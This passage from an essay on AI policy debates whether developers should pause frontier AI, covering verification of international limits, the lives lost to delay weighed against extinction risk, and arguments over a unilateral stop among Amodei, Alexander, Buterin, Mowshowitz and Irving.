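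The margin shrinks as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. If they cut the necessary computing power to a third each year, then after one year of the pause the 100,000-chip cluster would need about 13 months to train the same model, and after two years about four months. A long pause would have to keep lowering the permitted number of chips or also restrict research, which is much harder to inspect than chips.

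The speed limit would also be hard to verify. It lets a company run its newest model for safety research but not for improving its successor, and the same staff can do both on the same chips. An outsider with a power meter could tell whether a giant training run was going on, but not what the model was working on. Evaluators embedded at Anthropic might be able to tell, but it's hard to imagine China admitting such evaluators to its companies. So if verification makes an international pause infeasible, it makes an international speed limit at least as infeasible.

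A domestic rule is easier than an international one. The AI Futures Project claims that the American government could already require companies to pace development, with little setup time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about domestic rules, but more so about international ones. It still warns against ruling out an extraordinary international effort, since political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

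### The benefits of AI

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he writes about delay as someone who has seen the harm it can do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that superintelligence would kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since aging and disease will kill nearly everybody alive today within a few decades.

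About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent a third of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill 8 billion people. A one-year pause would therefore save lives on balance if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points, or by more than 0.75 points if AI would prevent every death. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Unless he thinks extinction is very unlikely, the lost benefits can't justify rejecting a one-year pause that reduced the risk that much.

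The lost benefits count for much more against a permanent ban. Fifty years without them would mean a billion deaths, the number expected from a 12.5 percent chance of extinction. The calculation leaves out people not yet born, who would never live if humanity went extinct, and it assumes that only AI beyond human abilities can deliver the cures. Advocates of a halt dispute that assumption, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would leave today's AI in use.

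### Whether safe AI can be built

Amodei's remaining reason not to pause is his belief that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the November essay of why Amodei is confident that he would notice if he were wrong. But even if Amodei is right, his belief is a reason to resume after a pause rather than to avoid one, because developers could use a year's pause to do the work that safety requires.

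A better reason for continuing is that safety researchers need capable models to study, as his comparison with bacteria suggests. On this view, a pause would leave them studying old models when the real problems lay in future ones. That was a good argument in 2023, but it is less persuasive from someone who considers today's models an almost endless source of insight, because researchers should be able to keep learning from them during a pause.

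Häggström thinks the danger is too close for this kind of gradual learning. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he wrote that 85 would have been more accurate.

Casar and Amodei are closer here than their slogans suggest. Casar wants to ban AI that people can't control, and Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. They disagree about who should decide and whether development should continue in the meantime.

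### Stopping alone

In autumn 2026, writers on AI safety argued about whether people who fear a catastrophe should stop on their own. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed SURA, the demand for a unilateral stop that Häggström supports. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as preferring a pause by everyone, including governments, followed by a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he wants those companies to stay ahead and use their lead for safety work.

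Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and has long admired Alexander. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects that the last plan is in practice the same as that of people who openly want to dominate AI, since both groups think they are the good guys who must get there first. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to quit.

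Amodei denies that Anthropic follows the plan Buterin describes. He wrote in November that his "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admitted that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a unilateral pause that avoids much of Karnofsky's objection. One company announces that it has stopped research on making models more capable. It defines the pause itself, which is easier than negotiating a definition, and moves its staff to safety work and products instead of laying them off. If others don't follow, it resumes training. The company would risk a few months of its lead but would learn whether its rivals were willing to stop.

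Anthropic's six-week delay looks a little like this, with staff moved to safety work and a possible extension. But Amodei didn't make its length depend on what rivals did, so OpenAI had no particular reason to respond. Irving admits that a promise to stop if others stop is also difficult, because executives would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their competitors were doing. Still, Anthropic could test whether its rivals are willing to stop, and doing so would set it back about as much as the delay it has already accepted.

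### Slowing down at 10 to 25 percent

Someone who puts the chance of a civilization-wide disaster at 10 to 25 percent can consistently refuse to stop alone if stopping alone would barely change the odds. Accepting only a small slowdown is harder to reconcile with that estimate, and Amodei has written of gaining an extra year or two. If six generations remain and each new model doubles the speed of research, his proposed law would add about six to nine months, and Anthropic's 14-day rule would add six weeks. If each model speeds up research by only a quarter, the law would add less than four months. By his own account of the danger, the agency would have to use its power to lengthen the wait.

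The thresholds could lead to a pause across the American industry. If an agency found that every American developer had reached a threshold without adequate safeguards, none of them could train a more capable model until it fixed the problem. Amodei has therefore rejected an unconditional halt while proposing a rule that could produce a conditional one. How strict the rule would be depends on the numbers he left to the agency.

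The law may also come too late. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and even a bill passed quickly might not take effect before agents have the skills that Amodei warned about in September. Until then, any slowdown at Anthropic depends on its own commitments, and its rivals have promised less.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant countries and companies. If Amodei said yes, his case against a pause would rest on feasibility, and he would have a reason to ask Washington to start negotiating one. If he said no, fear of China couldn't be his reason, and he would have to explain why the benefits of continuing outweigh a one-in-four chance that things go really, really badly.
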